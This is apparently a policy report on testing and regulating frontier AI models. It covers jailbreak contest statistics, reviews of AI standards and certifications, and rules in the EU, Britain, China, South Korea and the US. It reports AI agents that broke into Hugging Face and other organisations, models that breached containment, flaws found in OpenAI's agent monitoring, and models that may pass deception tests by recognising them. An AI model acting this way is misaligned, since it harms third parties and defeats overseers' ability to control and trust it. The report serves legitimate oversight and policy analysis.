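| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

At a 2.9% success rate per attempt, 50 independent attempts would have about a 77% chance of at least one success. However, an attempt can break a safeguard without producing useful help with a weapon, and it takes a specialist to judge whether the help is useful.

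Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8%. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Participants differed widely in skill, which the average doesn't show. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, ever broke through the safeguards, and they did so an average of 133 times each. An auditor who picked a few testers at random could easily hire only people who find nothing, and report that the safeguards held.

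The cheating ranking has weaknesses of its own. Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of office work, and the score counts a careless shortcut the same as a serious breach. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private, but readers therefore can't check whether the scenarios are fair. The company's own researchers write the tests, run them and publish the results.

Gray Swan has also worked with some of the developers it ranks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests the company ran with Gray Swan, whose tracker later ranked another OpenAI model first. This casts little doubt on a gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8%, but it would matter more to a buyer choosing between two models a percentage point apart. An outside reviewer could settle the question by rerunning a sample of the private scenarios.

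### Whether the findings changed anything

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before wider internal use and tightened its controls on training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also paused a large training run and restarted it on August 28, once the new requirements were in place. Some smaller runs remained on hold. METR's report came out only two days before the restart and did not cover OpenAI's remedies, so the incident itself probably prompted most of these changes.

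*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate exercise, carried out in July and August, that found new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes, according to *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (Collins, 2026).

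The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra did not stop its release. OpenAI did add monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, but it attributes this change to its own experience of running the model internally. The testers had no power to delay the launch, and OpenAI, which had set its own pass marks, was free to decide that the results were good enough. Earlier government tests had more visible effects because they found specific faults that developers could repair. A hole in a filter is easier to act on than a model's tendency to sometimes attack bystanders in simulations, which may require retraining.

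### What stayed unpublished

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR's 61-page report on its review of the monitoring system stayed inside OpenAI.

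Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects security or spares the company embarrassment. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The Hugging Face report handles this fairly well by stating at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers therefore have to trust METR on this point instead of OpenAI.

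Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The reader suggested that if developers won't grant it, the law should require them to submit to an inquiry after any sufficiently serious incident. Under such a law, investigators could write a harsh report without worrying about whether they would be invited back.

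## Technical standards and the bodies that write them

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, each using a test it had designed itself. A technical standard, a written set of requirements or methods for checking a product or organisation, could specify in advance which test to use. The main AI standards in use by December 2026 don't do this. They mostly cover how a company manages AI rather than how well its models must perform.

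### How a standard is made

EN 18286, the first European standard written for the EU AI Act, illustrates how such standards are usually written. In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, for standards on high-risk AI systems. National standards bodies appoint experts to the two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, and these experts negotiate each text until they reach a consensus. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its officials attend the meetings without a vote. It also said that about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

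A draft then goes to an enquiry, in which outsiders can comment, and normally to a formal vote. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the vote for AI standards that get a positive result in the enquiry, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would deal with any comments in the next version, so a standard may be published with a flaw that a critic has already pointed out.

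EN 18286 came out in July 2026. It became applicable on October 14, after the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that Commission representatives had blamed delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

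Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission, citing a questionnaire, replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the committee doesn't publish its experts' employers or its meeting minutes. In November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

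A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every drafting meeting for years. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and it gets an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for its standards work on every subject.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Companies can ignore a standard unless something else, such as a law that refers to it, makes it worth following. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. It can instead interpret the law for itself, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out, but then it has to show that its own approach meets those requirements.

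Public purchasing can have a similar effect without a new law. If a health ministry accepts chatbot bids only from certified companies, a supplier that wants the contract must be certified.

Private customers can write the same condition into their contracts, and insurers can require a certificate before offering cover. ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its AI voice agents through a private certification called AIUC-1, after 5,835 technical tests.

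Courts can also use a standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. In December 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released a preliminary draft of voluntary guidance on AI and cybersecurity. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the guidance could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A weak standard could therefore do some damage by letting a careless company cite its compliance as a defence.

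### What the main standards cover

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company using the framework assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where they arise, measures them and acts on the results. But the company decides how much risk to accept, so two companies can follow the framework faithfully and release models with very different safeguards. There is no official certificate for complying with the framework.

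In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST was still revising it in late 2026.

Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It requires an organisation to set up a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. The organisation can choose which of the standard's listed controls apply to it. In *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the quality management duties in the AI Act and found nothing in the standard about reporting serious incidents to authorities. They work for BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification.

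The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting those duties, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. ISO standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own objectives, whereas risk under the AI Act concerns harm to people. A company could therefore manage threats to its objectives well and still expose the public to harm.

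ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), these rules include criteria for staff competence, because the market is new. This should exclude certifiers who know nothing about AI. But a certificate still covers only what the underlying standard covers, so even an excellent certifier can't use ISO/IEC 42001 to show that a model is safe.

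EN 18286 addresses the product more directly. It requires a company to test and monitor each AI system it covers, and it defines quality as meeting legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. But it was written with high-risk systems in mind, such as software that screens job applicants. Naderi and colleagues estimate that for a company without such a system, about 16% of the clauses lose their content and another 37% need reinterpreting. They warn that such a company's certificate "collapses toward an empty statement" unless the company declares what it is measuring itself against.

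Most of the other European standards for the Act are unfinished. A draft on risk management went to enquiry in May 2026, and in July Naderi and colleagues still listed the standards on data, robustness and cybersecurity as drafts. The Commission is delaying the launch of standards for general-purpose models while it tests the existing code of practice, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

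#### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Private schemes have moved faster. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). The AICPA, which sets the criteria, is revising them and will take comments until January 15, 2027, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

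A SOC 2 report can show that a company controls who gets into its servers. It doesn't cover risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page take over an agent. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard meant to cover these risks. It has more than 50 controls, and since October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC have offered it jointly with SOC 2.

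In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser identifies several weaknesses in the standard. AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent", so the seller decides which of its products to submit. The seller also picks the auditor, and can satisfy some of the controls on safety and social harm with documents alone. AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The first auditor it accredited was Desai's firm, Schellman.

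AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they would lose money if a certified agent failed. This gives them a real incentive, but only to prevent losses that the policy covers. If a certified agent helps a criminal and nobody can trace the harm back to it, AIUC pays nothing. Buyers should still find the test results useful if they check which version of which agent AIUC tested and ask for the latest quarterly results.

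### One requirement, written two ways

A management standard requires a company to have a suitable process, while a performance standard requires its product to stay within a measured limit. A standard for resistance to misuse can take either form.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) take the management approach. To assess defences against manipulative prompts, an auditor checks that the developer has defined its safeguards, regularly has a red team attack the model, documents the findings, uses them to improve the safeguards and tracks suitable metrics. The guidelines do not set a maximum number of successful attacks for this control.

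A performance standard could instead require 3,000 attempts by attackers of specified skill, using specified methods, and fail the model if more than 20 succeed. If the true success rate were 1%, the expected number of successes would be 30, and the chance of 20 or fewer would be under 4%. A pass would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, as long as the attempts are independent.

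A hypothetical developer's red team succeeds in 5% of its attempts in January. The developer records every success, assigns the repairs, retrains its filter and tests again in June, when the rate is 2%. It legitimately passes the management standard, which requires progress, because it held the exercises, documented them and improved its safeguards. But at a 2% rate, the red team would succeed about 60 times in 3,000 attempts, so the developer would almost certainly fail the performance standard.

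Conversely, a small developer with no written policy might buy an excellent filter, allow only eight successes, and pass the performance standard. But it might not notice if an update broke the filter a month later. The two kinds of standard catch different failures, so a frontier developer should have to meet both wherever a sound test exists.

The size of the test affects whether a limit is fair. A rule allowing no successes in 300 attempts would protect against a model with a 1% rate roughly as well as the 3,000-attempt test, and it would be cheaper to run. But a better model, with a true rate of 0.5%, would fail the shorter test by chance about 78% of the time, compared with about 8% for the longer one.

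### Where measurement is too weak for a number

The Commission's checklist for reviewing European standards requires tests to be reproducible and requirements to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Some tests of language models could meet these conditions. For example, two laboratories should be able to agree on whether a filter was on, or on how often a particular version of a model refused a fixed list of requests.

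Resistance to attack is harder to measure, because the result depends heavily on the attacker. In Gray Swan's contest, about a quarter of the participants made all the successful attacks. A 1% limit means little unless the standard also specifies the attackers' skill, time and tools, and those details will go out of date as people discover new methods. Reproducibility also conflicts with the need to keep test questions secret. A standard could publish the method and let accredited laboratories keep their own questions, but someone would then have to check that the laboratories' tests are equally hard.

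For several of the most serious risks, a numerical limit would be premature:

- **Help with biological weapons.** Testers can count correct answers to questions about laboratory work. Nobody knows how to convert that score into the chance that a user would build a weapon, and the direct experiment is out of the question.
- **Unauthorised actions by agents.** Suppose a standard allowed a model to attack outside its task in at most 5% of runs. Astra would have passed on OpenAI's test, with 0%, and failed on the UK institute's, with 29.2%. The choice of test would have decided the outcome.
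- **Deception.** A low rate may mean that the model is honest or that it recognised the test.
- **Emotional dependence.** This harm has no agreed unit of measurement.

If a standard set a number that nobody can measure properly, developers would still train their models to score well on whichever test it named. For now, it's better to require a demanding process for these risks, with outside testers, full disclosure of the test conditions and a named person who has to explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable.

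### Who should write standards for frontier models

Four kinds of organisation could do the work.

| Writer | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Risk of capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National institutes, such as NIST and UK AISI | Can draft within months, though revisions may stall | Strong, especially where staff test frontier models themselves | Public bodies, but each answers to one government | Political pressure; reliance on developers for access |
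| International and European standards bodies | Usually years | Broad, but short of AI specialists | Many countries take part and outsiders can comment, though meetings are closed | Large companies can afford to send more people |
| Industry groups | Potentially fastest | Strongest, since developers know their own models | Weak, because members write rules for themselves | Highest |
| Regulators | Depends on the legal procedure | Often limited, though they can hire or borrow experts | Strongest, because they answer to elected governments | Lobbying; political pressure |

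NIST shows both the appeal and the weakness of a national institute. It has long experience of measurement and no product to sell, but the White House could tell it which subjects to delete. Britain's institute has run the difficult tests, though it still depends on developers to give it access voluntarily.

The members of an industry body, like the one that leading developers have discussed, would know best which attacks work. But they would also have the strongest incentive to set a low pass mark, because it would apply to their own products.

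If the standards bodies fail, the AI Act lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026, the Commission had no plans to do so, but it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The work should probably be split among several bodies. National institutes should write the test methods, because they have tried such methods on real models and have no sales to protect. Developers should contribute data on attacks and comment on drafts, but they shouldn't vote on the limits. Regulators should set the limits, because how many successful attacks the public should tolerate isn't a technical question. International bodies are well suited to writing management standards. Their process is slow, but that does less harm here because good record-keeping changes less from year to year than methods of attack do.

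This would still leave the problem of keeping the tests current. A regulation could require developers to use the latest version of an institute's test, so that the institute could add a new method of attack within weeks. But a harder test can make the same pass mark much stricter, so the regulator would have to review the pass mark whenever the institute changed the test.

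## Rules in the European Union, Britain and Asia

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a frontier model to assess and reduce the model's risks, but it doesn't limit how many attacks on the model may succeed. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to investigate developers and fine those that don't comply. Britain has more experience testing models but can't force a developer to submit one.

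### Which companies the AI Act covers

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The provider of a system or model is the company that offers it in the EU under its own name, even if it paid another company to develop it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that this definition applies whatever the company charges and wherever it is based. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have the same duties as Mistral in Paris.

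Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must also give certain information to companies that build on the model. Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

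Some models also carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Providers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence is exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk.

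The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in US state laws. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a provider can calculate it before training ends and the model's abilities are known.

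A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a modification that uses a third of the computing that went into the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For models without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

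Few companies will reach this threshold. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) per token. If the insurer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, that takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than 1/500,000 of the threshold. This result is sensible for the insurer, but somebody could remove a model's refusals with just as little computing and wouldn't become the model's provider either. The amount of computing used is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a modification makes a model.

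### What the Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explicitly requires outside evaluators, unlike the systemic-risk duties in the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

The Code's safety chapter requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

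Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, because testing every minor update from scratch would waste scarce experts' time. But the developer initially decides whether its new model is similar enough, and METR has already doubted Anthropic's judgement on a comparable question.

Developers should find it harder to claim that no qualified evaluator is available as the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules, defines who qualifies. In July 2026, the Office presented 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that evaluators should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. If the Office applied that strictly, it could exclude any firm that the developer pays, and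 so much of the existing market. With a score, it could instead accept an ordinary fee but mark down an evaluator that depends on one client.

Once a model is on the market, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. These commitments go further than what most developers have offered voluntarily.

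The Code requires outside evaluations rather than audits. Outsiders test the model for particular risks but don't have to judge whether the company followed its own safety framework. Checks on the company itself are largely internal. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The provider must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, computing and information. A well-resourced assurance team ought to find failures like Anthropic's 11-month filter gap.

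By August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, so a company that calls itself a signatory may not have made any commitments on dangerous capabilities.

### How enforcement works

The AI Office usually starts with a request for information. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for staying silent, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. These fines give the Office some protection against a dishonest developer, but only if it can find out that an answer is wrong.

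The Office can also evaluate the model itself, but must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under the text of Article 92 on ai-act-law.eu, it can do so if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

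If a scientific panel of 60 independent experts suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can prompt an investigation by sending the Office a "qualified alert". The Office can also investigate systemic risk without an alert.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can order the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A recall would have little effect on a model with published weights.

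Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses to give it access to a model.

Cases could take years under the draft procedural rules described in Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026). Each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to ten years in total. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, these rules are for proceedings about AI systems.

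### The AI Office's first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

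Some leading developers may not have received these first requests. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some providers, and the Commission declined to name the recipients. Informal talks can produce answers faster than a legal procedure, but outsiders can't tell what the Office asked or whether the company answered candidly.

Its approach to OpenAI and Anthropic became more formal in the autumn. On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks by their AI systems. The incidents included OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient.

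Members of the scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. These questions go well beyond the agreed scope of METR's inquiry. The Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

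ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was meanwhile testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cornelißen says ENISA got access on September 10, the day before a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models. By early December, the Commission had not announced any recall, fine or compulsory evaluation of a model under the Act.

#### Whether the Act covers an escaped model

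Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree.

The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers them. The argument is weak for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already available in the EU.

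The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions" either, but the Act defines this as trying out a system outside a laboratory to gather data, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's preamble, which exempts a company's own model only when its use is purely internal and doesn't affect people's rights. Agents that break into another organisation's computers may well affect those rights.

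The Commission therefore seems to have a good case on Sol and an uncertain one on the research model. If it loses the second case, the Act would be weakest for unreleased models, which customers and independent researchers can't test either. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the systemic-risk duties to any model above the computing threshold as soon as the developer starts using it internally.

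### High-risk systems and their deployers

The Act's "high-risk" rules apply to particular uses of AI, however powerful the underlying model is. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists as high-risk software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, as well as AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system can therefore be high-risk even if its model poses no systemic risk, and a system that uses a frontier model to answer restaurant queries need not be high-risk.

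The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and credit, the provider assesses its own system. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

The EU delayed these rules in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments left the duties of general-purpose model providers in force.

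| Rules | Date they apply |
| --- | --- |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025; the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026 |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | December 2, 2027, after a 16-month delay |
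| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2028, after a 12-month delay |

Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system and send the results to the authorities. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until January 15, 2027.

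The hypothetical insurer's assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only answers questions about claims. If the insurer also used the model to set prices for life or health insurance, that system would be high-risk and the insurer would need a rights assessment. Either way, users must already be told that they are talking to a machine.

The division of responsibility also affects where complaints go. The AI Office supervises a system when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A national authority would normally supervise the insurer's assistant, because the insurer built it on Anthropic's model. If the insurer thinks the fault lies in the model, it can report Anthropic to the AI Office through a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models.

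### Britain's institute

The British government opened its AI institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is not a regulator, so it can't demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

Its tests still found problems that OpenAI had missed, which shows how much a skilled public body can achieve without those powers. But OpenAI released Astra anyway, and a developer that dislikes such findings could stop cooperating.

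In July 2024, the British government promised to set requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it introduced no bill to do so in 2024 or 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a private member's bill in March 2025. It would have created an AI authority and required businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to let accredited outsiders audit them. Such bills rarely become law without government support. This one was also too broad, because small businesses, such as a hairdresser with a booking chatbot, would have needed the same few auditors as OpenAI.

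A narrower law could give the institute a right to test frontier models before release. Developers might then share only what the law required, whereas some now share more because they value the institute's help. That would be a drawback, but a legal right would matter most for the developers most likely to refuse voluntary testing.

### China and South Korea

China requires official approval before many chatbots can launch. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

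The developer can do the assessment itself or hire another firm, and officials then review the results and test the model. A technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk and requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Officials can order corrections or suspend the service, and other laws allow fines.

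The Chinese standard sets the kind of pass mark that Europe lacks, and its limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea. But much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination, business misconduct and violations of people's rights. Officials can decide fairly easily whether they approve of an answer about politics. It is much harder to test whether an agent might attack somebody's servers, and a model with that tendency could still pass the Chinese test. A non-binding Chinese framework from 2025 does discuss loss of control and help with weapons.

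South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in health care, hiring and lending. The law requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for managing safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The computing threshold for these duties is 10^26 operations, and the ministry can set further conditions.

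The Korean law relies on the developer's own assessment, although officials can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to deter a frontier developer, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. An order to stop a violation could matter more, but the maximum fine for ignoring one is the same.

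### Who should do the testing

| Place | Who tests frontier models | Against what | Main penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | The developer, and outside evaluators if it signed the Code; the AI Office can test too | The Act's duties and the developer's own safety framework | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal or recall |
| Britain | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The institute's own tests | None |
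| China | The developer or a firm it hires, then officials | A national standard with pass marks | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| South Korea | The developer | A general duty to manage risks | Fines of up to 30 million won |

A regulator that reads developers' documents can supervise many companies with few staff, but it mostly learns what they choose to write down. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to verify claims about computing and test results. Fines for misleading answers help deter deliberate lies, but they don't help when a developer has sincerely misjudged its model.

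Private auditors could check more companies than a public body could, and they could examine governance as well as models. But if the developer chooses and pays them, the regulator may receive falsely favorable reports, as Gujarat's pollution board did. The regulator would still need enough experts to notice when an auditor's work is poor.

A regulator that runs its own tests avoids that conflict of interest. It can also choose tests the developer would rather not run, as the British institute did with Astra. But it needs specialists who could earn far more at the companies they test, and its mistakes may go unnoticed if nobody else has the same access. Staffing is already a concern in Brussels. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank that was among the groups behind the open letter. Pour Demain considered the Office's planned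 staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU could combine these approaches by having outside evaluators do most of the testing while the AI Office repeats a sample of their work. The Act makes this harder than it should be, because the Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has is insufficient. It could instead rely on its power to investigate systemic risks, but a provider might challenge a routine spot check done under that power. A clear right to carry out random checks would remove the doubt.

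The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluators and will hold a workshop on them in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about who should grade the evaluators, what happens if they need to widen their investigation, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings. If the Office set those terms, evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate them with each developer, as METR did with OpenAI.

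## Rules in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, so the main binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and it has tried to discourage states from writing their own AI laws.

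### Three laws built on one template

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the two. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 requires no audit and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

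New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. An amendment in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July.

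| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the safety framework and audit |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
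| Extra duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments, including those for internal use | Same, plus registration every two years | Same, plus registration every year |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
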